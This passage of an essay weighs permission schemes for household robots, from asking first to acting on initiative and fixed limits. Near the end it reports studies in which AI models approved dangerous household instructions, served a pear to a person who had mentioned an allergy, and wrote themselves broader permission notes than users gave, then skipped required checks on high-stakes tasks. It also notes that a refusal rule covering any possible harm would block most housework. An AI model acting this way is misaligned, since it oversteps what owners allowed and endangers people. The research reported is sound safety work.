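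Some of this drop is unsurprising, since participants did have less control of the arm. They were also steering it themselves, and someone who never wanted to fold towels may not miss the feeling of doing it. But Collier and colleagues also cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who had more reason to want the help. Full autonomy took them significantly less effort than manual control, yet at the end they were, on average, more satisfied with manual control.

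When Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for α, about 54% of trials averaged at or near 0.5, the dial's starting position. About 20% were near full autonomy and 5% were fully manual. The researchers suspect that the starting position influenced people. If owners treat permission settings the same way, many will keep whatever tier the maker chose, which is a reason to ship robots with Ask first switched on.

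None of these three studies compared a robot that asks before starting a chore with one that starts without asking. They give better support for letting people control how a robot moves near them than for requiring approval of every chore.

### When nobody can answer

One objection is that asking fails when the owner is away, asleep or in danger. Supporters can accept the delay when the owner is away or asleep. The robot can leave the washing at the foot of the stairs until morning, or the owner can approve a few proposed jobs before going out. The drawback is that the robot may stand idle when it would be least in the way.

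Danger is different because waiting can cause the harm. Ghosh and colleagues accept that paternalism can be necessary when someone is unable to decide, such as when they are unconscious. Tort law, which covers private wrongs such as injury and trespass, has a similar idea called presumed consent. Sarathy and colleagues explain that a person who acts without permission may have a defence if they reasonably believed the other person would have agreed if asked. This usually applies in emergencies, when there is no time to ask. For example, someone who breaks a child's arm by pushing them out of the path of a car is not liable for the injury.

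People who usually want control seem willing to make exceptions. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), a study of a robotic wall, participants often preferred to start the wall's actions themselves but also imagined it detecting an older person's fall. They recognised that if the wall failed while giving more physical help, such as moving someone out of a wheelchair, it could cause serious injury.

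A narrow exception could therefore require that serious harm is close, that nobody able to decide can answer in time, and that the person has not already refused this kind of help. The robot would take the smallest step likely to work and stop as soon as somebody took over. In a home, that might look like this:

| Situation | What the robot may do unasked | What still needs approval |
|---|---|---|
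| Someone is on the floor and does not respond to the robot's voice | Call for help | Lifting or moving the person |
| A pan is smoking and nobody responds | Sound an alarm and switch off the hob | Carrying the pan |
| The owner has missed a tablet | Give a reminder the owner has agreed to | Any further step, such as telling a relative |

When the robot detects a possible fall, it asks whether the person needs help before calling an ambulance, because its software may be wrong. Someone lying on the carpet may be doing yoga, and a question is less disruptive than an unneeded ambulance.

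Some people can answer a robot's question without being able to give valid consent. Sarathy and colleagues note that the law requires the capacity to consent, which young children and some people with mental disorders lack. A five-year-old's yes, for example, does not give a robot permission to use scissors. Safety may sometimes require overruling a refusal from someone with dementia, but supporters of Ask first would leave that decision to a carer.

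María's case is harder because she has already objected to the robot alerting Matthew. If she falls and does not respond, the robot cannot presume that she would want it to alert him. It is best to ask her before an emergency what the robot should do if she cannot answer. She might allow a call to an ambulance but not to her son. Her answer would be a standing rule, so even a household that otherwise keeps to Ask first would need a few permissions from the tier above.

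## The case for robots that act on their own initiative

If a robot waits for orders or approval, its owner still has to notice each chore that needs doing or answer the robot's questions about it. Supporters of the own-initiative tier can argue that this is often the more tiring part of housework.

### The work of noticing

In *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor*, Daminger (2019) calls this work "cognitive labor" and divides it into four steps: anticipating a need, identifying ways to meet it, deciding among them and monitoring the result. Washing a child's football kit can involve all four, even though putting it in the machine takes about a minute. Somebody remembers on Tuesday that there is a match on Thursday, works out whether the kit can go in with the towels, decides when to run the machine, and checks on Wednesday night that the shirt is dry.

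Daminger's research involved 70 college-educated parents of young children, from 35 couples, who logged every decision they made outside work for 24 hours and then discussed the entries in interviews. *How Couples Share "Cognitive Labor" and Why it Matters*, Daminger's summary in Behavioral Scientist, explains why anticipation is such a burden. Couples can put off an important decision until a convenient time, but anticipation is hard to schedule and easily interrupts work or rest. It also happens mostly in one person's head, where a partner can't see it. In 26 of the 32 different-sex couples, the woman did more of the cognitive labour. If such a couple bought a robot that worked only on command, most of its orders would probably come from the person already noticing what needed to be done.

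The tiers divide the four steps differently:

| Step | On command | Ask first | Standing rules | Own initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | Owner | Robot | Owner, when setting the rule | Robot |
| Identifying options | Mostly owner | Robot | Owner, when setting the rule | Robot |
| Deciding | Owner | Owner | Owner, in advance | Robot, perhaps subject to a veto |
| Monitoring | Owner | Mostly owner | Mostly owner | Robot, with the owner checking |

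A robot that asks first already relieves the owner of anticipating what needs doing. The owner still makes the decision, the step that Daminger associates most closely with power and that the men and women in her study shared about equally. An owner might be glad to give up the noticing and still want to decide. One reply is that most of a robot's decisions would be tiny. The couples in the study talked over daycare centres and second strollers together, but few people want to discuss a damp towel, and every question from the robot interrupts the owner.

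Robots that act on their own initiative can also meet needs that nobody foresaw. If someone leaves the freezer door ajar on the way to work, such a robot can close it. A robot that acts only on command does nothing, and one on Ask first sends a message that its owner may not read until lunch. A standing rule helps only if the owner anticipated the problem.

However, ODISSEI's *The division of cognitive labor in the household*, which describes a Dutch research project, calls this work "hard or impossible to outsource or automate". Owners might also end up monitoring what the robot has done instead of what the house needs.

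### What families value in paid help

Families who pay for help at home often want the helper to act without being told. *Nanny Families* (Eldén and Anving, 2019) draws on interviews with Swedish parents who employed nannies and au pairs. One mother, Ofelia, was less happy with her first au pair, who did her assigned tasks but never thought of starting the laundry. A later au pair kept track of packed lunches and noticed when a child needed new shoes. When that au pair left, Ofelia felt that the whole job of running the family had come back to her, though she said her husband noticed no difference.

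Au pairs are probably the best human comparison for Own initiative, but some of the details support lower tiers. Much of what Ofelia praised was reminding. An au pair who asks whether a boy needs new shoes has noticed a need and left the decision to his mother, as a robot on Ask first would. Samuel and Stina, who had four children, began by giving their au pair a daily schedule, a separate cleaning list and a "very thorough review" of what they expected, rather than leaving everything to the au pair's judgement. An au pair also arrives with years of experience of living in homes and knows, for example, that a birthday card isn't rubbish.

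Eldén and Anving show how the wish for flexible, self-starting help can push an au pair past the 25 hours a week that Swedish rules allow. A robot has an advantage here because it can do the extra chores without anybody working unpaid overtime, provided no remote operator is controlling it.

### What 1X promises

1X sells NEO partly as help with anticipating what a household needs. Jang and colleagues write that NEO frees up "valuable mental space" by scheduling appointments, setting birthday reminders and keeping grocery lists, all of which the robot could do without moving its arms.

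Apart from its ambiguous promise of "help where needed", 1X mostly describes physical work as something people request. In the same announcement, Børnich says people can now "ask a humanoid robot for help, and help is granted". In a later 1X press release about NEO's software, he says the robot can turn "any prompt into new actions" and could teach itself nearly anything "you could think to ask", which still leaves the owner to think of the task.

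### The Hertfordshire experiments

Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire asked people how much initiative they wanted from a companion robot. Adeline Chanseau, one of the researchers, describes the first experiment in Robohub's *Robot companions are coming into our homes* (2016). Participants could switch on a separate cleaning robot themselves, tell the companion to switch it on, or let the companion do so when it detected that cleaning was needed. Most wanted the companion to act without being asked, though the article gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the majority.

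People who were more controlling, and people who were more anxious about robots, expected more initiative from the robot and were more willing to delegate to it. Chanseau suggests that people have become used to devices acting semi-autonomously, but this doesn't explain why controlling people would want more initiative than others. Perhaps controlling people cared more about having a clean floor than about giving the order, and anxious people preferred to deal with the robot as little as possible.

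*How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality of a task* (Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same group, describes the middle option differently. In this version, the companion switched on the cleaning robot once the user had acknowledged it, which sounds more like Ask first than On command. If so, participants preferred a robot that acted without asking to one that asked first, which is what supporters of Own initiative need to show.

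The 2019 paper reports a further experiment, with 50 people aged 19 to 80, in an ordinary British house that the university owns. Each person did four tasks with Sunflower, a wheeled robot with a tablet and a tray. They did each task twice, once with the robot making the decisions and once deciding for themselves. Sunflower navigated by itself, but an experimenter in another room controlled its messages, tray and dance steps.

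| Task | When the robot decided | When the person decided | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Lego figure | It showed the next instruction when the person had finished a step | The person said "next" | 78% for the person deciding |
| Booking a blood test | It chose and booked a time | The person picked from free times | 84% for the person deciding |
| Dancing | It made its own moves | It copied the person's moves | 48% for the person deciding, 26% for the robot |
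| Carrying biscuits | It drove to the living room alone | The person steered it by voice | 78% for the robot deciding |

Carrying biscuits was the only task for which a majority preferred to leave control to the robot, and this is weak evidence about initiative. The robot, Sunflower, offered to carry the biscuits in both versions, so people were choosing between steering it and letting it find its own way. Some also found the steering difficult or thought the robot was ignoring their commands.

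The blood test scenario comes closest to Own initiative. In one version, the robot brought up the test, chose a time and booked it without asking. Only 12% preferred this, and some participants said they felt "infantilised". Most preferred the version in which the robot raised the need and found free times but left the choice to them, as it would under Ask first. Supporters can answer that a diary is unusually personal, since an appointment commits someone's time in a way that hanging up a towel doesn't.

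Chanseau and colleagues found no correlation between wanting control and wanting an autonomous robot on any of the four tasks, unlike in the cleaning experiment. These tasks posed different choices, so they don't refute the earlier result, but one experiment is weak evidence that controlling owners want to delegate more. In a thesis covering this research, *How People's Perception on Degree of Control Influences Human-Robot Interaction*, Chanseau (2019) concludes that people generally want more autonomous robots but still want control over most tasks.

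### From a vacuum to a machine with hands

In the cleaning experiment, the companion only had to judge when to start one chore. An owner who chose that option could predict what it would do, so the option was much like a standing rule to clean when there is dirt. A robot with hands has to choose among many chores and decide where things belong. Most people agree that crumbs on a carpet should be cleaned up, but a heap of paper on the floor may be something a person needs, such as a tax return.

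A robot vacuum that starts at a bad moment is usually just noisy, though Robohub mentions a woman in South Korea whose vacuum caught her hair while she was asleep. A robot with hands could also break things or throw them away. The 2019 experiment could not explore this because the university's ethics rules kept Chanseau and colleagues from using glasses instead of biscuits.

The preference for unprompted vacuuming therefore probably extends to similar chores that are frequent and dull, have an obvious end, and carry little risk, such as wiping an empty table. It is less certain to extend to clearing the table first, because the robot has to decide what to do with everything on it.

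### Keeping mistakes small

Supporters can argue for initiative on reversible chores only, meaning those whose effects the owner could undo in a minute or so with nothing lost. That would include folding a blanket but not washing a wool jumper on a hot cycle. This limit fits the findings of a questionnaire by Chanseau and colleagues, in which the tasks people generally rated as critical were those where a mistake would be irreversible or hard to correct, such as cooking rice until it turned to porridge.

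A robot can also make some acts reversible. Instead of recycling old papers, it could put them in a box for a week so that anyone who missed a letter could get it back. It would also need to record where it found things, since moving keys is reversible only if somebody can find them.

Another safeguard is for the robot to learn from what the owner undoes. If the robot folds a blanket onto a shelf and the owner puts it back on the sofa, the software can treat that as a sign that the blanket should stay there, though the owner may just have been cold. If the owner leaves the blanket on the shelf, that is even weaker evidence of approval, because people put up with many things they dislike and may not notice others. A cautious design would stop doing a chore after one or two reversals but would never take on new kinds of chore just because nobody had complained. Wider permission would change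 the robot's settings, so a person with administrative permission should approve it.

When the robot learns this way, the owner still has to find and correct each mistake, which is monitoring, one of the four steps the robot was supposed to take over.

### How a veto window works

Suppose the robot finds a wet towel on the bathroom floor. It checks that towels are within its scope, then announces, aloud and on the household's phones, that it will hang the towel on the rail in five minutes. It doesn't touch the towel until then, and anyone can cancel by speaking, tapping the phone or pressing a button on the robot. If somebody objects, it cancels the task and doesn't announce it again ten minutes later. If nobody does, it looks again in case someone has gone in for a bath, and then starts. People should still be able to cancel after that, since they may realise what the robot meant only when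 they see it move.

All this depends on somebody hearing the announcement, understanding it and having time to respond. The owner may be asleep or in a meeting, and a guest doesn't have the app. A child may hear the robot without knowing that children are allowed to stop it. The announcement can also be too vague. "I will tidy the living room" doesn't warn anyone that a half-finished jigsaw is about to go back in its box. If the robot makes thirty announcements a day, people will stop listening, and their silence will no longer mean that they agree.

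Suppose a robot announces 20 chores a week, and its owner would object to two of them but sees only half the announcements in time. With a veto window, where the robot goes ahead unless the owner objects, it would do one unwanted chore. If it had to ask first, it would do no unwanted chores, but it would leave nine welcome ones undone because nobody answered. The veto window is better if the unwanted chore does less harm than leaving those nine undone. That is clearly so if the robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf, but not if it puts a box of family letters in the recycling.

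This calculation probably overstates how well the veto window works. It assumes that owners are as likely to miss an announcement they would object to as any other, but the robot may be most likely to misjudge a situation when nobody is there to correct it. For example, a robot shouldn't tidy a room while a guest is asleep on the sofa, but the sleeping guest won't hear the warning.

One remedy is to start the veto window only when someone able to object has received the robot's message, and otherwise to have the robot ask first. But then the robot would do little in an empty house, where it could be most useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that a household robot working while its user is away could be five times slower without losing its value. Supporters who want robots to work while the owner is out have to give up the veto window and rely on the chores being reversible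 and on a report the owner can read after coming home.

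## The case for matching permission to the risk of the task

Supporters of matching permission to risk want the owner to choose a tier for each chore, based on how bad a mistake would be, instead of one tier for the whole home. A household could let its robot fold blankets without asking but forbid it to throw away any letters. Where possible, the robot would follow rules that the owner wrote. Supporters can accept much of the case for asking first and much of the case for initiative, because the two cases are mostly about different chores.

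People already seem to want smart-home permissions that depend on the task. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) propose attaching permissions to the actions a device can perform rather than to the device as a whole. In their online study of 425 people, the access participants wanted to allow differed starkly between actions. A robot with hands is an extreme case because it can both fold a towel and open the front door.

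### Four robots and six tasks

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of one household robot, the Stretch 3. Participants watched a short video of the robot at work, then read a description of each version and rated six statements about it from 1 to 5. The statements covered control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility, and the average rating was the score for sense of agency.

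The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each feature of a robot raises or lowers the score. The score starts at 3.365 for a robot that the user drives. Autonomous action lowers it by 0.865 points, and the involvement of a third party lowers it by 1.996. When both apply, the model adds back 0.980 points.

| Robot | Description | Calculation | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
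| User-controlled | The user drives it from anywhere | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| Programmed by the user | It learns chores from the user's demonstrations, and the user can take over with a controller | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | It takes commands and also starts some chores unasked | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| Driven by a third party | A professional operator does chores that the user schedules | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |

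The 0.980 interaction means that the two losses overlap. Autonomy lowers the score by 0.865 points if the user did the programming, but makes almost no further difference if a third party is already involved (−0.865 + 0.980 = +0.115). People seem to mind a robot acting by itself much less than they mind somebody else deciding how it acts, which is the main support here for rules that owners write.

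Participants whose written answers expressed trust in the third party gave scores 1.250 points higher. That raises the remotely operated robot's score to 2.6, about the same as the score for the robot the user programmed.

In the second part, participants ranked the four robots for eight household tasks of differing risk. Yang and colleagues dropped two tasks because participants had understood them differently. Watering plants and fetching the mail were the least risky of the remaining six, and participants preferred the fully autonomous and user-programmed robots for both. More than a third of participants worried about security or trust, for example because an operator might see their packages and address.

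For the middle cases, feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother, people most often wanted to drive the robot themselves, but they disagreed about the second choice. One person compared an operator who fed the dog to a pet sitter. The roughly 20% who said they distrusted third parties all ranked the robot they had programmed above the operator.

The riskiest tasks were preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching prescribed medicine after surgery. For these, participants overwhelmingly ranked the user-controlled robot first, and the fully autonomous robot ranked last.

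The study had only 21 participants, all aged 18 to 34 and recruited at an American university, and 18 of them were women. They had little experience of living with robots and judged descriptions rather than using one. Having to control a robot while it made a snack might have changed some of their rankings.

The four robots also fit the tiers only loosely. The fully autonomous one combined the On command and Own initiative tiers. The user-programmed one learned by watching rather than following a written rule, and part of its higher score may be due to the controller that came with it. Any real robot of that kind would also run a lot of the maker's software. Most importantly, no robot in the survey asked before acting. A parent who would rather operate the robot than leave an allergic child's snack to it might have accepted a robot that asked them to approve each ingredient.

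### A permission table for one household

The table below assigns a tier to each of ten chores in a home with two parents, a dog and a five-year-old who is allergic to nuts. The severity of the worst likely mistake sets the starting tier: Own initiative if slight, Standing rules if moderate, and On command if severe. If nobody could undo the mistake, the chore moves down one tier. The fourth column gives a condition that limits the chore's scope. When that condition doesn't hold, the robot asks first, or leaves the chore alone if the tier is already Ask first or lower.

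| Chore | Severity of a mistake | Can the family undo it? | Who may be present | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding blankets | Slight | Yes | Nobody using them | Own initiative |
| Wiping an empty table | Slight | Yes | Nobody sitting at it | Own initiative |
| Picking up toys | Slight | Not if it breaks up a half-built model | Child in bed or out | Standing rules |
| Watering plants | Slight | Not if the plant drowns | Anyone | Standing rules |
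| Moving old papers to a holding box | Moderate | Yes, for a week | Anyone | Standing rules |
| Putting those papers out for recycling | Moderate | Not after collection | An adult at home | Ask first |
| Loading the dishwasher | Moderate | Not if a glass breaks | Child out of the kitchen | Ask first |
| Feeding the dog | Moderate | No | Child away from the bowl | Ask first |
| Fetching a parent's tablets | Severe | Yes, until someone swallows one | Parent awake, child elsewhere | On command |
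| Making the child's snack | Severe | No | A parent driving the robot | Direct control |

The starting tiers are a judgement, and a more cautious family could start every task one tier lower. Most of Yang and colleagues' participants would have fed the dog by driving the robot themselves. They would probably have driven it to fetch the tablets too, but a patient who can read the label has a good chance of catching an error before it does harm.

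Judging whether a mistake can be undone is harder than it looks. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) grade the actions of software agents on five levels of reversibility. Full restoration requires a complete record of the earlier state, an actor who can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Putting old papers in the holding box can meet all three conditions. Taking out a letter that a remote operator then reads does not, because the operator will still know what it says after it is back in the drawer. Restoring the old state can also destroy later changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that someone had made since. Similarly, a robot that undid its tidying after a child had started a new game would disrupt the game.

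Some software already assigns approvals in this way. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a web browser agent, sorts actions into always, maybe and never irreversible. The agent asks before taking an always irreversible action and takes a never irreversible one without asking, while a language model decides whether those in the middle group need approval. In a home, most chores would fall in the middle group. Reversibility also can't replace severity, as Waghmare and Sufi stress. The tablets are a severe risk even though anyone can put the bottle back.

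The people in the room can affect how the robot should do a chore as well as whether it should start. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid putting a can on a table in a kindergarten. A can 2 cm from the edge may fall if a running child bumps the table, so the robot has to leave a 10 cm margin.

Engineers usually estimate risk by multiplying severity by likelihood, but the table leaves out likelihood, which a family can learn only by watching its own robot.

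### Permission that grows with experience

Many people would like a robot to start with little freedom and earn more. In *Towards Natural Language Environment*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 52 people clean a virtual apartment in groups of four, with one playing the human and three playing robots. In interviews afterwards, some participants wanted high autonomy for routine jobs, several wanted the robot to consult them about unfamiliar ones, and many wanted it to gain autonomy as it learned their habits. In the recordings, most of those playing the human took full control at first and handed it over as tasks succeeded. But the "robots" were people who could already recognize trash, so trust may grow faster in that setting than it should with a machine.

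In a trial with the dishwasher, the robot might ask before every load for the first few weeks, with an adult watching some of them. If the family then wants to try Standing rules, the robot should start its first unprompted loads while somebody is in the house. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes a similar method called "gated exploration", in which the system tries a new level of autonomy only when a human who can judge the result is present. Its tests were simulations of a delivery robot and a self-driving car.

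Promotion needs a clear test, and Weber and Taneja (2026) propose one for software agents in *The Digital Apprentice*, with a separate tier for each skill. A skill moves up only if people correct its output less often than before, the remaining rate of corrections is low, and a person records their approval, so the agent can't promote itself. Taken literally, a robot that had made no mistakes from the beginning could never meet the first condition, because its correction rate couldn't fall. A family would therefore do better to rely on the other two.

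Weber and Taneja also point out that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped looking. They recommend planting occasional checks. For example, a kitchen robot might propose putting the wooden salad bowl in the dishwasher to see whether anyone objects.

Demotion should be easier than promotion. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, a skill loses its tier automatically when corrections become too frequent or the situation is too unfamiliar, and regaining it requires new approval. They use the rate of corrections so that ordinary small errors don't constantly move a skill between tiers. A family could count a badly stacked plate toward that rate but still return the robot to Ask first after one broken glass.

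A software update is another reason to demote the robot, even if nothing has gone wrong. The family tested one version, and the update may have replaced the part that chooses how to grip a glass. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) suggests that each grant of permission should list the kinds of change that leave it in force. Any other change would suspend the grant before the robot's next action, however harmless that action looks. The list might include a correction to the app's clock, but it would not include a new model for handling objects.

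If the maker sends a new model every two weeks, though, the robot will never finish a trial. The maker could say which chores an update affects, but the family would have to trust that the maker is right.

Zhang and Zhang also distinguish an agent's current authority from a ceiling that the user sets at the start. A good record can raise the agent's authority only up to that ceiling. The ceiling might be Standing rules for the dishwasher, but for the child's snack it would stay at Direct control however well the robot had done everything else. Manufacturers and the law may set lower ceilings.

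Permissions should also expire, because homes change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that authority can become inappropriate even when the agent hasn't changed, for instance when its surroundings no longer resemble those it was evaluated in. A rule about knives that was sensible in March may be dangerous in June, when the baby has learned to crawl. If the rule expires after three months, somebody has to reconsider it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) goes further and calls for continual checks, with access ending automatically when an agent no longer meets the required standard.

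The shortest grants of permission last for a single movement. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for robots that gives the planning model no standing permission. The model needs one lease for the task, another for each action, and a third before it opens the gripper or pours, since those steps may be irreversible. A separate, faster model grants or refuses each lease after checking the current camera images. The checks lengthened simulated tasks by less than 2%. No owner could approve so many steps by hand, so leases this short add a second check beneath the family's table rather than replacing it.

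### What a hundred faultless runs prove

Suppose the robot has loaded the dishwasher 100 times without a fault. If its true error rate is p per load, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. A robot with a 3% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing its first 100 loads without a fault.

Statisticians often use that 5% as the cut-off and treat the corresponding error rate as the highest that is still plausible given the record. After n faultless runs, this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, so it is known as the "rule of three". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the limits for 20 and 50 runs. The other rows use the same formula.

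| Faultless runs | Error rate still plausible | Errors a year at that rate, with one run a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 51 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 21 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 |

The true error rate may be much lower than the limit, but a family can't know that from the record, and 3,000 daily runs would take more than eight years. Eleven badly folded blankets a year are nothing to worry about, but eleven snacks with nuts in them could kill the child, and no trial a family could run would rule that out. A clean record can therefore justify promotion for chores where an occasional mistake is tolerable, but where a mistake could be severe, the ceiling has to be based on something other than the record.

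Even the 3% assumes that the runs are independent and that the next one resembles them. A hundred loads of the same twelve plates are more like one test repeated than a hundred separate tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, makes the point that for unfamiliar objects, the number of different objects a robot has handled matters, not the number of attempts. The record therefore provides very little evidence of how the robot will handle the crystal glasses that come out at New Year. It also includes only the faults that somebody noticed.

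Makers could help by pooling records. If 10,000 robots each loaded a dishwasher once without a fault, the upper limit on the fault rate would fall to 0.03% in a day. That rate would be an average across many kitchens, so a robot might still do badly in one with a dark worktop and clear glass bowls. A pooled record could reasonably shorten a family's own trial if the maker also published the failures.

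### When the same chore is safe in one place and dangerous in another

One objection to the table is that a chore's risk depends on the situation. In *GuardianBench*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can distinguish safe instructions from dangerous ones in the same scene. They made 1,512 pictures of household scenes and paired each with two ordinary instructions, only one of which was dangerous. In one living room, lighting a scented candle on the coffee table is fine, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill brings the flame close to the curtains. Experts scored severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplied the scores, with 9 as the threshold for danger.

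On average, the 13 models in the main comparison judged both instructions correctly for 24.1% of the pictures, while tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25%. The models approved most instructions, passing 88.1% of the safe ones but catching only 30.1% of the dangerous ones. They included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their makers have since replaced.

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. Zhu and colleagues tested six, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks that mostly involved a hazard. Without the safety layer, the models caused or risked harm in 9% to 77% of runs. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of someone who had mentioned a pear allergy one round earlier. With the layer, four models controlling a real robot arm had no harmful runs, but each did only 13 runs, so an error rate of about 21% is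 still plausible by the formula above.

Supporters can answer that the tier assigned to a chore should be a maximum, which the robot may lower but never raise in response to what it sees. For example, a robot with a standing rule to clear the table would stop and ask if it saw a lit candle there. If it missed a hazard, it would still have only the freedom the family had already accepted for that chore. This limits the harm from bad judgement but doesn't remove it, since a robot allowed to fold blankets could still drop one on a heater. The family could add "away from heaters" to the scope, but it won't anticipate every hazard.

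### Settings that nobody maintains

The other objection is that few people will keep such a table up to date. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a study of robots that give reminders, families wrote rules with four parts, which were a time, a place, the family members involved and the state of the environment. They also had to decide how long a condition should last before the robot acted and how often it should repeat the reminder. Ten chores with rules like these would need at least forty settings, not counting exceptions. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) cites earlier research on "if this, then that" rules in smart homes, which become harder to manage as they multiply and can conflict, run at the wrong time or trigger one another in endless loops.

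A specific rule such as "never open the desk drawers" leaves a robot less to interpret than a short rule about values such as "put our privacy first". Han and colleagues found that their household models mostly failed to follow instructions of the second kind. They give two reasons: the models had difficulty identifying which action served the value, and the models tended to keep their default choice.

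A better answer is to make it harmless for owners to neglect the settings. The robot could treat any chore as Ask first if it isn't in the table or its grant has expired. Owners would then write a rule only when they were tired of approving the same chore, and a family that ignored its settings for a year would get annoying requests for approval instead of a robot that acts on outdated permissions.

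Makers could also supply a ready-made table for owners to adjust. Most owners would probably leave it alone, and the rules would then be the maker's. By Yang and colleagues' figures, that would lose much of the benefit of owner-written rules, because a program from a third party reduced people's sense of agency more than autonomy did.

Letting the robot pick up permissions from conversation, so that "stop asking me about the dishes" became a rule, would be easier still but could lead it to skip checks on riskier tasks. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem in software agents. During small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, a user told the agent that it needn't keep asking, and the agent wrote itself a note for later sessions. In later simulated tasks with much more at stake, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check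 in 66% to 81% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, compared with under 1% for both without the notes. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in coding, although all the notes came from coding.

The researchers graded 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. A robot could guard against this by reading the rule back before saving it, such as "I'll load the dishwasher without asking, on weekday evenings, until the end of March," and having someone with administrative permission confirm it. But careful wording isn't enough, because agents that kept the full conversation instead of a note also overstepped in 10% to 60% of cases. The confirmed rule therefore has to go into a list that separate software checks before the robot moves, so that the model that plans the chores can't reinterpret it.

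## The case for fixed limits that owners cannot change

Asking first, acting on initiative and matching permission to risk all depend on the owner choosing sensible settings. Supporters of fixed limits don't think that is enough to keep people safe. They want the law to require makers to build in limits, so that a robot moves slowly near people and never walks about with a knife, whatever tier it is on. The owner could still use any of the tiers within those limits.

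### People who never chose the risk

An owner can see whether a robot folds towels neatly, but not whether its software will keep it upright on a wet floor. Even a long faultless trial at home can't rule out rare errors. The maker can test many robots, push them until they fail and compare software versions. Ordinary appliances already have fixed limits for similar reasons. A microwave oven switches off when the door opens, and no setting overrides this, because few cooks could judge how much radiation would leak out.

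People other than the owner have even less say. A toddler can't agree to anything, a guest doesn't see the settings, and a downstairs neighbour may not know about the robot until a tap it left running floods their flat. The owner's permission may be enough when the robot could damage only the owner's property, but it is a poor justification when the robot falls on someone else's child.

### The energy of a fall

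Some hazards hardly depend on permission. A 30 kg robot walking at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary human pace, has this much energy of motion:

½ × 30 kg × (1.4 m/s)² ≈ 29 joules

If the same robot topples from standing and its centre of mass drops 0.9 m, gravity can release nine times as much:

30 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 265 joules

The robot would have to run at about 4.2 m/s to carry as much energy as a fall releases. That energy is the same under Direct control as on Own initiative, because the robot weighs the same. The tier can affect how often the robot walks around and whether anyone is watching.

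A person underneath would rarely receive all 265 joules, because the floor and the robot's own body absorb some of the energy and its motors may slow the fall. Injury also depends on which part of the robot lands on which part of the person. The figures are more useful for comparing designs:

| Design | Energy when walking | Energy released in a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kg, 1.4 m/s, 0.9 m drop | 29 J | 265 J |
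| Half the walking speed | 7 J | 265 J |
| Half the weight | 15 J | 132 J |
| Half the drop, because the robot kneels before it topples | 29 J | 132 J |

A lower speed limit makes a robot's collisions much gentler, but it doesn't soften a fall from standing. How hard the robot falls depends mainly on its weight and height, which owners can't change in the settings.

A stop button that cuts the power may also make a robot balancing on two legs collapse, although a wheeled robot with a broad base would stay upright. Someone who presses the button to keep the robot's arm away from a child could bring the robot down on the child. A walking robot therefore needs a way to stop that keeps its motors on until it has sat or knelt down.

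### Built-in limits and refusals

Designers can limit force through hardware or software. A weak motor or a clutch that slips under heavy load limits the force even if the software fails. A software limit estimates the force at each joint, for example from the motor current, and stops the arm when the estimate passes a threshold. It can be stricter near people, but only if the sensors detect them.

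Padding lowers the force of a collision by bringing the robot to a stop over a longer distance. The average force is roughly the energy divided by that distance. If padding absorbed all 29 joules over 1 cm, the force would be about 2,900 newtons, but over 5 cm it would be about 590. The Figure 03, a humanoid that Figure has tested in homes, has foam-padded limbs and touch sensors that can detect a force of three grams, according to a product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq, a legal news site.

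A limit on what the robot may carry also matters, because a 5 kg pot that slips from 1.2 m lands with about 59 joules of energy, twice that of the walking robot.

Fixed limits on force still work when the robot has misunderstood the situation. But they don't prevent harm that takes almost no force, such as giving a snack with nuts to a child with an allergy. To prevent that, the robot has to refuse the task or leave it to a person.

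The roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues in *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (Robohub, 2016) that robots should sometimes refuse instructions. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot standing behind a chef to pick up a knife and walk forward. Scheutz's group gave its robot a general rule that it may decline an instruction that could possibly cause harm. Taken literally, this rule would let a robot decline most housework, since even carrying a glass of water could possibly hurt somebody. A usable rule would have to specify how likely and how serious the harm must be.

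Scheutz acknowledges that much depends on context. A ball thrown out of a window may land harmlessly in the yard or make a driver swerve. A child could also trick the robot by pretending to play catch and then ducking. Lu and colleagues found with GuardianBench that AI models still have difficulty judging such situations.

Fixed refusals are most dependable when the robot needs to understand very little to follow them. The rule "Never walk while holding a blade" protects a chef the robot hasn't noticed, but it also prevents the robot from carrying clean knives across the kitchen to their drawer.

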